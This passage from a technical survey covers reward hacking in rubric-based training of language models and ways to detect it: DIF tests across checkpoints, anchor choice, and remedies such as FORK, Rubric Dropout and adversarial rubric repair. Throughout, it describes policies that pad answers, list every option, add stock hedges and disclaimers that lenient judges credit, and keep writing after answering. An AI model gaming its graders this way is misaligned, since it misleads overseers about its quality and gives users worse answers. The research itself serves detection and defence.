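In the three-parameter model, the floor is a fixed property of the item, but a policy can learn the phrases that a lenient judge accepts. Suppose the judge credits 70% of poor responses that contain a certain hedge and 5% of those that don't. If 5% of poor responses contain the hedge, the floor is 0.08. If training raises that share to 90%, the floor becomes 0.64, although neither the criterion nor the judge has changed. Developers would therefore have to remeasure the floor with the policy's current phrases.

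*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* appears to show such a rise, but the trained policies also failed more criteria, which left more opportunities to give credit wrongly. The paper compared a judge from the same family as the training judge with a stronger one, on physician-written criteria that were not part of training. The weaker judge gave credit that the stronger one withheld in 27.5% of verdicts for the untrained model and in 44% to 46% for the trained policies. Based on the average scores, the stronger judge failed the untrained model on about 46% of the criteria and the trained policies on about 74%, so the weaker judge credited roughly 60% of the failures in both cases.

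The number of undeserved credits rose, but the judge's leniency towards failures apparently did not. The policy had no direct incentive to learn phrases for these criteria, so the floor may still rise on the criteria used in training. Researchers would have to run the deletion test at several checkpoints to check this.

### Marking every option

The deletion test can't detect exhaustive enumeration, because the required content is present. If a response lists ten possible diagnoses and a criterion requires one of them, deleting that diagnosis would remove the credit, as it should. A floor estimated from the verdicts alone wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the model gives a high quality estimate to a response that meets many criteria. An outside rating could place such a response near the bottom of the quality scale, and the criterion would then seem to have a high floor, but that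 wouldn't show whether the judge was lenient or the response had listed everything.

The editing experiments in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* suggest that this kind of padding raises the reward more than empty mentions do. The table shows the change in reward, in points out of 100, when the researchers added material to 300 answers in each domain.

| Domain | Naming an item without analysing it | Adding correct, relevant but unrequested material |
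|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 |
| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 |

Some of the credit in the last column may have been generous. But in science, the judge gave no credit for empty mentions, and 195 of the 300 naming edits left the reward unchanged. The science criteria require specific derivations, which a policy can't fake by naming a concept. Added material still raised the reward by 10.8 points, so a low guessing floor doesn't protect against padding.

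Examiners face the same problem with select-all questions, where a student can mark every option. Suppose four of ten options are correct. If the score counts only correct marks, marking everything earns full credit. Formula scoring subtracts points for wrong choices so that blind guessing gains nothing on average. For a question with one correct answer among k options, each wrong answer costs 1/(k − 1) of a point. In the select-all example, each wrong mark costs two-thirds of a point:

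| Strategy | Correct marks | Wrong marks | Share of correct options found | Formula score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks the four correct options | 4 | 0 | 100% | 4 |
| Marks three correct options | 3 | 0 | 75% | 3 |
| Marks all ten options | 4 | 6 | 100% | 0 |

Formula scoring removes the benefit of blind guessing but allows informed guesses. A student still gains by marking any option that has more than a 40% chance of being correct.

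A rubric usually lists only the correct options, so a scorer can subtract for wrong ones only by examining the response itself, as precision rewards do. Formula scoring also has no obvious penalty for "see a doctor if you are worried", which is too vague to count as a wrong choice. It doesn't automatically deal with incompatible answers either. A response might tell the parent to see a doctor today and also say that waiting until next week is fine, and a judge that looks only for the first instruction would mark it as met. The Medical Council of Canada's rule of giving zero for a second diagnosis would catch this, but only on questions that allow one answer.

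## Comparing a policy with its earlier self at equal quality

A single measurement of the guessing floor can't show whether it rises during training. A test for differential item functioning (DIF) can be used to check for such changes by comparing the base policy with a later checkpoint, which is a copy of the policy saved during training. The base policy is the reference group and the checkpoint is the focal group. A criterion is suspect if the checkpoint meets it more often than the base policy does at equal quality.

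Nobody appears to have run this test between checkpoints of one policy, or on rubric criteria. The evidence comes from the test's statistical properties and from studies of differential item functioning (DIF) in language models on fixed benchmarks. Both suggest that the test is only as reliable as the quality measure used to match the checkpoints.

### The Mantel-Haenszel procedure

The Mantel-Haenszel procedure sorts responses from two policies into strata of similar quality, compares the policies within each stratum and combines the comparisons. Suppose doctors who haven't seen the rubric for the feverish baby rate 200 responses from the base policy and 200 from a later checkpoint, and their ratings put 100 of each policy's responses in the low-quality stratum and 100 in the high-quality one. The judge then marks whether each response tells the parent to have a doctor see the baby today.

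| Stratum | Base policy meets the criterion | Checkpoint meets the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 20 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| High quality | 60 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

For each stratum, the analyst multiplies the base policy's passes by the checkpoint's failures and divides by the 200 responses in the stratum. The sum of these numbers is the numerator. The denominator uses the checkpoint's passes and the base policy's failures in the same way:

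α = (20 × 50/200 + 60 × 20/200) / (50 × 80/200 + 80 × 40/200) = (5 + 6) / (20 + 16) = 11/36 = 0.31

This is the common odds ratio. At equal quality, the base policy's odds of meeting the criterion are 0.31 times the checkpoint's. ETS converts the ratio to a scale called delta:

D = −2.35 ln α = +2.79

A positive delta means that the criterion favours the focal group, here the checkpoint. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, give the usual size categories:

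| Category | Condition |
|---|---|
| A, negligible | D is between −1 and +1, or not significantly different from 0 |
| B, intermediate | Everything between A and C |
| C, large | D is at least 1.5 in either direction, and significantly beyond 1 |

With 400 responses, the standard error of D is about 0.53, so the criterion falls into category C. For a criterion that the base policy meets half the time, a delta of 1 corresponds to a pass rate of about 60% for the checkpoint, and a delta of 1.5 to about 65%.

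The size of the effect can also depend on quality. Here the odds of a pass quadrupled among low-quality responses but rose only 2.7-fold among high-quality ones. A rising guessing floor would produce this pattern, because it mainly helps responses that would otherwise fail. For example, a new floor of 0.375 would raise a 20% pass rate to 50%, but a 60% pass rate only to 75%. The Mantel-Haenszel procedure averages over such differences. Logistic regression can test for them by letting the gap between the groups vary with quality, as Wallin and Huang (2026) explain in *Differential Item Functioning*, a review of DIF methods.

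### When most criteria are gamed together

Matching responses on the rubric total fails when the policy games most of the criteria. An analyst might choose this method because doctors' ratings are expensive and analyses of school tests usually match pupils on the test score itself.

Suppose a rubric has ten criteria of equal difficulty and discrimination. Training leaves the quality of the responses unchanged, but teaches the policy phrases that multiply its odds of meeting each of eight criteria by 2.72. An average response then meets each of these eight 73% of the time instead of 50%. Only better answers meet the other two criteria more often. The table compares the correct result with what the analyst finds among responses that meet exactly five of the ten criteria.

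| | Each gamed criterion | Each honest criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Delta at truly equal quality | +2.35 | 0 |
| Base policy, responses with five criteria met | 50% | 50% |
| Checkpoint, responses with five criteria met | 55% | 29% |
| Delta when matched on the total | +0.5 | −2.1 |

The checkpoint collects more of its five points from the gamed criteria, so fewer come from the honest ones. Other totals give similar results. With enough responses, the analyst would classify the DIF on the eight gamed criteria as negligible and flag the two honest ones for large DIF against the checkpoint. Leaving the criterion under test out of the total doesn't solve the problem, because the total still includes the other gamed criteria.

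More data would not help either, as Wallin and Huang show. Let δ be the amount by which training shifts the log-odds of meeting a criterion at equal quality. On an item curve with discrimination a and intercept d, the checkpoint's log-odds are aq + d + δ. If every checkpoint response were better by c and every shift smaller by ac, the result would be the same:

a(q + c) + d + (δ − ac) = aq + d + δ

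The verdicts therefore can't distinguish a policy that games eight criteria from one that has improved overall but fallen behind on two. In Wallin and Huang's example, three of five items are sound and the other two favour the focal group by 0.6 and 0.8 logits, the unit of log-odds. An analyst who wrongly assumes the item with the 0.8-logit bias is sound will credit the focal group with 0.8 logits of extra ability and find the three sound items biased against it.

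This kind of absorption also occurs with realistic data. In *CurveShift*, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared language models released before and after September 2024 on competitive programming problems. In a simulation, they gave the newer models an extra 0.5 logits on hard problems, then fitted one model of ability and difficulty to all the problems and looked for the advantage in the residuals. They recovered only 0.016 logits. The rest had raised the estimates of the newer models' ability and changed the estimates of the hard problems' difficulty and discrimination. The uncertainty interval around such an estimate can be narrow, so an analyst may confidently conclude that there is no DIF when there is a lot.

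### Purification and anchors

The traditional remedy is purification, in which the analyst tests every item, removes the flagged ones from the matching score, and repeats. Wallin and Huang warn that it works only if the items left in the score are sound. In the rubric above, the first round removes the two honest criteria. The second round then matches responses on the gamed criteria and gives each of those a delta of exactly 0 and the honest ones −2.35, which is the reverse of the truth. If the policy had gamed only two of the ten criteria, purification would have removed those two and produced the correct result.

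Some newer methods choose the quality shift that minimizes total DIF. When criteria discriminate equally, this amounts to assuming that the median criterion is sound. Presence-based criteria make up about nine-tenths of the weight in RubricHub-style rubrics, so a policy that games coverage could easily shift the median.

The analyst can choose sound criteria, called anchors, in advance instead of searching for them in the data. Meng and colleagues estimated each model's ability from easy and medium problems, then held that estimate fixed while examining the hard ones. Simulations with a planted advantage of 0.45 logits gave an estimate of 0.50 under this method. In the real data, the size of the estimated advantage still depended on the choice of anchors. The newer models' advantage on hard problems was 0.72 logits with easy problems as anchors, 0.32 with medium ones and 0.45 with both.

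A rubric has no obvious equivalent of easy problems that nobody has gamed. If the policy has learned to game the anchors, it looks better than it is, which hides gaming on other criteria. Real gains on other criteria look like gaming when the anchors measure a skill the policy has not improved.

### Absence-based criteria as anchors

Absence-based criteria are natural candidates for anchors, because a policy can't meet them by adding material. Personality researchers similarly word some statements positively ("I am talkative") and others negatively ("I am quiet"). Someone who agrees with everything will agree with both. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) applied this check to a standard personality inventory. Differences between people mostly reflected the trait, but differences between language models mostly reflected a general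 tendency to answer in one direction. In a rubric, real improvement should raise the pass rates of both kinds of criteria, whereas padding should raise only those of presence-based criteria.

The table shows pass rates before and after training, converted to log-odds, from Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the strong judge. Either the absence-based or the presence-based criteria serve as the anchor. The deltas are approximate because individual responses aren't matched on quality.

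| Type of criterion | Change in log-odds | Delta, absence-based anchor | Delta, presence-based anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | +0.64 | +1.7 | 0.0 |
| Lists certain items | +0.79 | +2.0 | +0.3 |
| Has a certain style or tone | +0.23 | +0.7 | −1.0 |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | +1.49 | +3.7 | +1.9 |
| Mentions a topic | +0.96 | +2.4 | +0.7 |
| Avoids a named fault | −0.26 | −0.4 | −2.2 |
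| Contains no false statements | +0.12 | +0.5 | −1.3 |

With the absence-based anchor, four of the five presence-based types exceed 1.5, the threshold for a large effect. With the presence-based anchor, only disclaimers favour the trained policy by that much, and avoiding a named fault looks like the most suspect criterion type. An analyst who matched on the whole rubric would get close to the second result, because presence-based criteria carry most of the rubric's weight.

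The absence-based anchor is more plausible here, but it probably exaggerates the gaming. Answers nearly tripled in length in this run, which gave them more room for faults, so the anchor underestimates the policy's improvement. The two types of absence-based criteria also moved in opposite directions. Using only named faults as the anchor would raise every delta by about 0.4, and using only false statements would lower each by about 0.5. With so little weight on absence, a rubric of 30 criteria might contain only two or three anchors, too few to sort individual responses by quality.

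Disclaimers gained 0.85 logits more than specific facts regardless of the anchor, a difference of 2.0 on the delta scale in both columns. Wallin and Huang describe methods for testing such differences between pairs of items, which remain identifiable even when the common scale isn't. The difference requires no extra ratings to calculate and gives a reason to look at disclaimers before specific facts, though it doesn't show which of the two criteria is at fault.

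### Matching on an outside rating

Matching on a rubric-free rating avoids the circularity. These ratings fell during the run in the table, so matching on them would give the presence-based criteria even larger deltas than matching on the absence-based anchor does. Padding raises pass rates without raising the rating, so this method could also reveal padding that the judge credits correctly, which the deletion test cannot.

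However, the rating can also be biased. If raters penalise length, they may give a complete but padded answer from the checkpoint the same rating as a short, incomplete one from the base policy. The checkpoint will then appear to have an unfair advantage on every criterion that its answer legitimately meets. Asking raters to score content and concision separately, and matching on content, would reduce this problem, although raters may not keep the two apart.

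Noise in the quality ratings also biases the comparison. Suppose the checkpoint's responses are on average one standard deviation worse than the base policy's, and the ratings have a reliability of 0.57, the correlation that Schmidt and colleagues found between two annotators. When a response from each policy has the same rating, the checkpoint's is still likely to be worse, because a weaker policy's high ratings are more often due to luck. The expected gap is (1 − 0.57) × 1 = 0.43 standard deviations. On a criterion with a discrimination of 2, that gap alone gives a delta of about −1.6, which could hide a good deal of gaming. If the checkpoint has improved instead, the bias reverses and sound criteria look gamed. Averaging several ratings of each response reduces the error in both cases.

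The two policies must also overlap in quality. Meng and colleagues checked their result with the Mantel-Haenszel procedure and found an odds ratio of 1.84 in favour of the newer models, but only the lower ability strata contained both older and newer models. A checkpoint whose rubric scores have risen sharply would have the same problem if the analyst matched on the rubric total, because the comparison would mostly be between the checkpoint's lowest-scoring responses and the base policy's highest-scoring ones.

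### Real learning also raises flags

Even with a perfect measure of overall quality, DIF would not be the same as gaming. If training teaches a policy only the warning signs of serious illness in babies, the trained policy will meet the criterion for those signs more often than the base policy does in answers of equal overall quality. The test will flag that criterion even though the policy has learned what the rubric's author wanted.

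Meng and colleagues found that, after correcting for a small bias in the method, the newer models had an advantage of about 0.40 logits on hard problems, enough to raise the solve rate from roughly 18% to 25%. These are real solutions that pass tests, so the DIF reflects an uneven gain in ability.

Maeda and Lu found the same ambiguity in school tests. They analysed 42,180 English and mathematics items to find words associated with DIF. Words such as "narrator" and "summarize" were associated with items that favoured girls, probably because girls wrote better than boys with the same total score. Writing is part of what the tests are meant to measure. Maeda and Lu suggest that the DIF analysis flagged writing items, and not the others, because writing items were in the minority. The total score used to match pupils mostly reflected the other skills. In a rubric dominated by coverage, criteria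 that require judgment could be flagged for the same reason.

Matching on narrower scores can remove such flags, but it sometimes also removes flags that reflect real differences. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests that a model should refuse. They sorted the models into three bands by overall tendency to refuse and found DIF on 13 of 398 items. They then scored direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text separately. When they matched models within each type, only one flag remained. The 13 flags may have arisen because the overall score mixed different behaviours. But Stewart and colleagues point out that each narrower score comes from the same items they were testing, so matching on it could also have hidden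 real differences between the developers.

A flagged criterion therefore needs a content check. The analyst can first have a reference panel re-mark the same responses and repeat the DIF test with the panel's verdicts. If the effect disappears, the training judge was probably too lenient. If it remains, the responses do contain the required content, and raters can test whether it improves the answer by comparing a sample of responses with and without it, as in the editing experiments. A policy that names the right warning signs would pass both checks. One that writes "watch for any worrying changes" should fail the first, and one that adds an irrelevant list of correct facts should fail the second.

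### Too few responses per criterion

DIF analysis needs far more data than a rubric normally provides. Maeda and Lu say it requires hundreds or even thousands of examinees per group for each item. Their comparison of girls and boys had about 1,300 of each. If the invented Mantel-Haenszel example had only 16 responses from each policy, the same pass rates would give a standard error of about 1.9. The delta of 2.79 would then not differ significantly from zero, so it would count as negligible under the ETS rules.

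The developer has both policies and can sample more responses to the same prompts, but this takes a lot of work when every response needs a rating and a dataset may contain hundreds of thousands of criteria. Pooling criteria of one type takes less work. The analyst should treat each combination of prompt and quality level as a separate stratum to avoid Simpson's paradox. Pooling 50 prompts, each with one disclaimer criterion and 16 responses from each policy, would reduce the standard error from 1.9 to about 0.27 if the pass rates were similar to those in the example. The result would describe disclaimer criteria in general and could miss a single badly worded one.

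A small stratum contributes nothing if all its responses come from one policy or have the same verdict. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) applied the Mantel-Haenszel procedure to safety tests in about ten languages and got no result for about 32% of the combinations of item and language, because strata were sparse or empty. Almost all the rest fell into category C, because the ETS thresholds were designed for small effects and the languages differed greatly. The deltas for Mahmoud and colleagues' run suggest that training on rubrics also produces large changes, so ranking criteria by delta may be more useful than sorting them into A, B and C.

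Another option is to predict DIF from a criterion's wording. Maeda and Lu trained a language model to do this for test items. Its predictions explained 32% of the variation in DIF between girls and boys, but only 4% between Native American and white students, the comparison with the least data. They explained 8% to 20% for the other six pairs of groups. These items had already passed bias reviews, so little DIF was left to predict. Prediction might work better for rubric criteria, which have had no such review and often use similar wording to request disclaimers. It would still need a large set of criteria with reliable DIF estimates, which doesn't exist yet. Maeda and Lu also stress that a word associated with DIF need not cause it, so rewriting a criterion to avoid the word may not reduce its DIF.

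Even thousands of rollouts come from only two policies. A significant result means this checkpoint differs from this base policy, but another training run with the same rubrics might game different criteria. Stewart and colleagues have a milder form of this problem, because models from one developer share training methods and are not independent examinees. Researchers would need to repeat the comparison over several training runs to learn whether a type of criterion is generally prone to gaming.

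### DIF in language-model benchmarks

The largest effects in this literature come from translation. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave about 100 language models the same questions in different languages. The questions were 250 mathematics problems from MGSM, in 11 languages, and 400 knowledge questions from Global MMLU, in seven languages. They tested whether each question became harder or easier in translation than the overall effect of the language would explain.

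| | MGSM | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Tested items with significant DIF relative to English | 48.3% | 31.8% |
| Range across languages | 34% to 63% | 21% to 69% |
| Average size of the shift in difficulty | 1.14 logits | 1.50 logits |

Swahili had the highest rate on Global MMLU and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM. For a model whose ability matched the item's difficulty, the shift changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points on average over both benchmarks, and by about 38 points among flagged items. A benchmark can therefore rank models similarly in two languages even when many of its questions differ in difficulty between them.

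Dhar and colleagues chose as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least between languages. In MGSM, this gave 63 anchors and left 187 items to test. They used the same responses to choose the anchors and to run the test, and by design the tested items were the less stable ones. If none of the anchors had DIF, the MGSM rate would be about 36% of all items. The average shift ignores direction, so ordinary estimation error makes it larger. They tested only difficulty, because discrimination varied so much between languages that they could not find stable anchors for it. All their models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and both benchmarks were translated from English.

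Choosing anchors this way would be risky for a policy trained on rubrics. In the earlier example, the eight gamed criteria become easier by the same amount, so they keep their order relative to each other. The two honest criteria change rank and look unstable, so the analyst would probably choose gamed criteria as anchors. Translation is less likely to cause this problem, because nobody optimises the models to benefit from most of the translated items.

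Removing items with high DIF can also change which of two similar models appears better. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, studied DIF between model families such as Llama and Qwen on five benchmarks. After three rounds of purification, they kept the half of the items with the least DIF, while preserving the mix of subjects and difficulty. The overall rankings hardly changed. But on four of the benchmarks, 30.9% to 47.1% of the pairs of models from different families that had been within one percentage point of each other swapped places, compared with 11.4% to 25.2% for random halves of the same composition. On the fifth, removing items with high DIF caused no more reversals than random selection.

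Similar models from the same family also swapped places about ten percentage points more often than with random halves, so differences between families explain only part of the effect. Zheng and Yang don't establish which ranking is correct. Their result is still a warning for rubric training, because GRPO compares rollouts from one policy, and those rollouts often have close rewards. Deleting flagged criteria could reverse many of these comparisons, and if the matching variable was poor, the new order could be the wrong one.

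All these tests need groups that the analyst defines in advance. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, use a latent-space model that doesn't. It places every model and every item on a map and gives the log-odds of a correct answer as

θ + β − distance between the model and the item

where θ is the model's overall performance and β is the easiness of the item. A model does better than its overall performance would suggest on items close to it, and worse on distant ones. Items that favour the same models end up near each other.

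Luo and colleagues fitted this model to the answers of 1,348 language models to 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. The questions in one navigation task formed two separate clusters, one of 145 questions whose correct answer was "No" and one of 105 whose correct answer was "Yes". Some models evidently did better when a particular answer was correct, a preference that may have little to do with navigation. The correct answer was more closely related to a question's position on the map when the evaluators scored the option's letter instead of its text, so part of the pattern came from the scoring method. Luo and colleagues then estimated how much each model gained from such preferences. Two models differed by only 14 correct answers, but leaving out this gain moved them hundreds of places in opposite directions in the ranking.

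For rubrics, such a map could reveal an unexpected form of gaming, for instance if rollouts from late in training clustered around criteria that a single stock phrase satisfies. It would need many responses to the same prompt, because criteria from different prompts have no responses in common. It also doesn't solve the matching problem, because if a policy games nearly every criterion, its estimated θ will rise and the map may show nothing unusual. The analyst must still read the criteria and responses in a cluster to find out why they belong together, as Luo and colleagues did with the navigation questions.

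### Tracking parameters across checkpoints

With more than two checkpoints, an analyst can follow the difficulty of each criterion throughout training. A sudden drop in difficulty for one type of criterion would suggest when the policy found a shortcut. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints can't show that timing.

Researchers have already used item response models to score long series of checkpoints, but they held the item parameters constant. Hofmann and colleagues applied their benchmark method to between 61 and 94 checkpoints from each of six models. The scores fluctuated less between checkpoints than they did with randomly chosen questions. On the science benchmark ARC, the total variation fell from 10.2 to 3.3. Fixed parameters are reasonable there because the models were not being rewarded for their benchmark answers, but in rubric training the assumption of constant difficulty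 needs testing.

Yazdani and colleagues do the opposite and update the difficulties at every training step. Recording these estimates would provide data on drift with little extra work, but like matching on the rubric total, it could not distinguish gaming of every criterion from a general improvement in the policy. Their model fixes average quality at 0, so either change would make the criteria appear easier. Only differences in drift between criteria are informative, and the network may obscure even those when the criteria have similar wording.

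A developer could put the checkpoints on a common scale by keeping a fixed set of responses from the base policy and other models, and having the judge and the outside raters mark them again alongside each new checkpoint's responses. Changes in the marks for the old responses would show that the judge or the raters had drifted, for example after an update to the underlying model. If those marks stay the same while a criterion becomes easier for new responses of equal rated quality, the change comes from the policy. Training runs with a planted bias would be a good test, since the experimenter knows which feature the policy is exploiting and roughly when the exploitation began.

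## Rewarding precision and repairing rubrics

Several groups have tried to stop coverage gaming without first finding the criteria that the policy exploits. Some change the reward to penalise padding, and others repair the rubric before training starts. Item statistics need to be compared with these remedies, one of which has produced policies that judges prefer to the untrained model even when the judges don't see the rubric.

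### Counting the sentences a response needs

Ryu and colleagues keep the rubric reward as a measure of coverage and add a measure of precision. Their combined reward, FORK, calculates precision in four steps:

1. A language model splits the response into units of about one sentence each and discards greetings, headings and transitions.
2. For every criterion that the judge marked as met, the model lists the units responsible. Each criterion has one credit, which these units share equally, and a unit can collect credit from several criteria.
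3. The model sets a threshold for the response. Units with at least that much credit count as necessary.
4. The model marks each unit as factually correct or not. A single error makes the whole unit incorrect.

Precision, P, is the share of units that are both necessary and correct. If R is the ordinary rubric reward, then

FORK reward = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

With β = 1, this is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either is low. A larger β gives more weight to coverage.

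Suppose Response B, the page about the baby's fever, has ten sentences, and the threshold is 0.5.

| What the sentences do | Sentences | Credit for each | Necessary and correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name warning signs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Explain how to take a temperature | 2 | 1/2 | 1 (the other contains an error) |
| Recommend fluids | 3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Describe what causes fever | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Suggest a call "if you are worried" | 1 | 0 | 0 |

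Response B has a precision of 0.2, which lowers its reward from 0.69 to 0.31. Response A has only two sentences, but each supplies something that a criterion requires, so its precision is 1 and its reward rises from 0.59 to 0.75. FORK therefore ranks A above B, whereas the rubric reward alone ranked B higher.

The three sentences about fluids all fall below the threshold because they share one credit. If the policy cut two of them, the remaining one would count as necessary and B's reward would rise to 0.49. FORK therefore rewards the policy for making each point only once. It can also penalize padding more severely than MetaRubric, whose score for relevance and concision can at most halve the reward.

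FORK offers little protection against hedging. Its instructions tell the model to accept the judge's verdicts when matching units to criteria, even if it would have judged differently. Suppose a two-sentence response suggests calling a doctor "if you are worried" and giving no medicine before then. If a lenient judge accepts the hedge, this response scores 0.75, the same as A.

### Preferences after training with FORK

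Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on RubricHub's medical prompts with several rewards. GPT-5.4 then measured coverage and precision. It also compared each policy's answers with the untrained model's, without seeing the rubric.

| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Wins against untrained model | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 22.6 | 46.6 | – | 2,432 |
| Standard rubric reward | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1% | 9,195 |
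| Two generic criteria added | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Heavier absence-based weights | 36.4 | 24.2 | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| OnlineRubrics | 38.7 | 26.8 | 10.6% | 8,736 |
| Preference over the untrained model | 27.5 | 47.5 | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0% | 3,533 |

The standard reward produced a more extreme version of the preference reversal that Mahmoud and colleagues found. FORK kept about three-quarters of the standard reward's gain in coverage, with answers less than half as long. On HealthBench, FORK had almost the same coverage as the standard reward (25.2 against 25.9) but won 74.1% of comparisons, while the standard reward won 7.1%.

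FORK raised the win rate from 3.1% under the standard coverage reward to 68.0%. The abstract understates this improvement because it gives the starting figure as 10.6%, which is the win rate of OnlineRubrics. That method, from Rezaei and colleagues, compares the current policy's responses with a control policy's at every training step and adds criteria based on the differences.

Two of the paper's examples show that the standard reward taught the policy to keep writing after it had answered the question. Asked whether allergies cause coughing, the policy answers and signs off with "Stay well! Qwen". It then adds a note, signs off again, and starts two more rounds of largely the same advice. In a physics example, it correctly calculates the work done by a force, then adds a verification step that wrongly calls the force conservative and contradicts the result.

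Adding the two generic criteria to the rubric raised the win rate by only 1.2 points. One required every part of the response to be necessary, and the other required every claim to be correct. When Ryu and colleagues instead had a model apply the same two tests to each sentence and used the result as precision, the win rate was 44.0%. A long answer will nearly always break an all-or-nothing rule somewhere, so probably most rollouts failed both criteria and removing one bad sentence earned no extra reward. The sentence-level version also combined precision with coverage through the harmonic mean, which may explain part of the difference.

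FORK's closest rival is a reward in which a judge model compares each rollout with an answer from the untrained policy and gives 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, without analysing sentences or criteria. The policy trained with this reward won nearly as often as FORK's, but its coverage was five points lower. Its reward was also similar to the final test, although the test used a different judge model.

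FORK's lead over the other rewards depends partly on the judge's instructions. When Ryu and colleagues tried a second set of instructions, FORK with β = 1 won 84.8% on the medical prompts. They didn't retest OnlineRubrics and the other coverage rewards, which had done so badly under the first set. But one variant of FORK rose from 14.3% under the first set to 65.2% under the second, so a poor result under one doesn't guarantee a poor result under the other. FORK beats the untrained model under both sets, but is known to beat the coverage rewards only under the first.

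In science, with β = 1.25, FORK won 61.5% of comparisons and the standard reward 38.6%. FORK lost more coverage on one outside benchmark, ResearchQA, scoring 58.9 against 64.4. The item-response reward of Yazdani and colleagues also shortened responses, but it has no rubric-free win rate to compare with FORK's.

### What FORK counts as necessary

Models are not very good at judging whether a sentence is necessary. The model that Ryu and colleagues chose for training correlated with the majority verdict of three frontier models at 0.70 on factual correctness but only 0.53 on necessity. They introduced shared credit to get around this weakness.

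To test it, they took 40 answers from the untrained model, containing 723 units in total, and removed units in order, starting with those labelled unnecessary. The rubric reward hardly changed until 40% of the units were gone. When a model labelled the units directly, without shared credit, the reward fell steadily from the start.

This test can show only that a response scores as well on the rubric without the deleted sentences, so a useful fact that no criterion mentions also counts as unnecessary. If the baby rubric had left out the instruction to see a doctor today, including that instruction wouldn't change the ordinary reward, but FORK would penalise a policy for it. FORK therefore needs a more complete rubric than the ordinary reward does.

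A policy might also learn to write longer sentences, because true but needless remarks go unpenalised when they share a sentence with something necessary. In a related test, Ryu and colleagues used whole lines instead of sentences as units and had a model judge necessity directly. Answers grew from 4,312 to 5,775 characters and the win rate fell from 44.0% to 37.8%. These results fit the concern, although lines also divide a text less consistently than sentences do.

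### Removing criteria at random

In Rubric Dropout, Yang and colleagues leave the rubric and the judge unchanged but ignore a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step, always keeping at least three. All rollouts for a prompt are scored on the same criteria, so their rewards remain comparable. The idea is that a shortcut aimed at one criterion, such as an opening summary that always passes for good organisation, earns credit only in the steps when that criterion counts.

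They measure gaming by overclaim, which is the share of criteria that the training judge accepts but a stronger judge rejects. The table shows the score that the stronger judge gave on outside benchmarks, averaged over steps 400 to 600.

| Policy and domain | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
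| Qwen3-4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

For the largest policy, dropping half of the criteria reduced overclaim from 40.4% to 37.2% in medicine and from 37.3% to 29.5% in science, so most of the undeserved credit remained. In medicine, the best checkpoints with and without dropout scored about the same (31.5 and 31.2). Dropout mainly slows the later decline, so a developer who knew when to stop training would gain little from it in medicine.

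Random variation between runs could explain some of the medical results. Yang and colleagues repeated only one configuration, the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with half of the criteria dropped, and its two runs scored 26.2 and 23.1. That 3.1-point difference is larger than the two-point medical gain for the largest policy. The science gains of six to seven points are more convincing.

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that dropout helps against padding. If each criterion drops out with probability f, a response's expected lead over its group shrinks by the factor 1 − f, and GRPO's rescaling then cancels this. What remains is noise, with variance

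f(1 − f) × Σ wⱼ²δⱼ²

where δⱼ is the response's verdict on criterion j minus the group's average verdict. This noise is greatest when the lead depends on one heavy criterion. Suppose a concise answer leads its group only because it tells the parent to see a doctor today, while a padded answer leads because it meets four minor criteria. At 50% dropout, the concise answer loses its whole lead in half of the steps, but the padded answer loses all of its lead in only one step in 16. Dropout may therefore work against narrow tricks while leaving broad coverage gaming mostly intact.

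The experiments don't settle this, because the stronger judge also marked criteria and nobody compared whole answers without a rubric. Yang and colleagues did observe that, late in science training, every answer from the policy without dropout reached the length limit and was mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists.

Yang and colleagues also tested POW3R, which uses an item statistic directly by raising the weight of criteria on which the rollouts differ. It scored 27.0 in medicine, below the 28.2 of ordinary training, and its overclaim of 42.2% was the highest of any medical run with this policy. They suspect that it concentrates training on the criteria that the policy is learning to game. The result is a reason for caution about POW3R but does not refute it, because they ran it only once and their version had no categories or smoothing over time.

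### Attacking the rubric before training

The remaining methods try to fix the rubric before a policy can exploit it. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model attacks each rubric by writing an answer that meets every criterion but fails the task. If the judge gives the answer full marks, a separate model, which doesn't see the rubric, checks whether the alleged defect is real and serious. A repair model then rewrites the rubric until the answer loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the sound criteria have survived. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds but stops after three without an accepted change.

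For example, if the question is "What is the capital of France?", an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks because the rubric checks only the city's name. The repaired rubric also checks its location.

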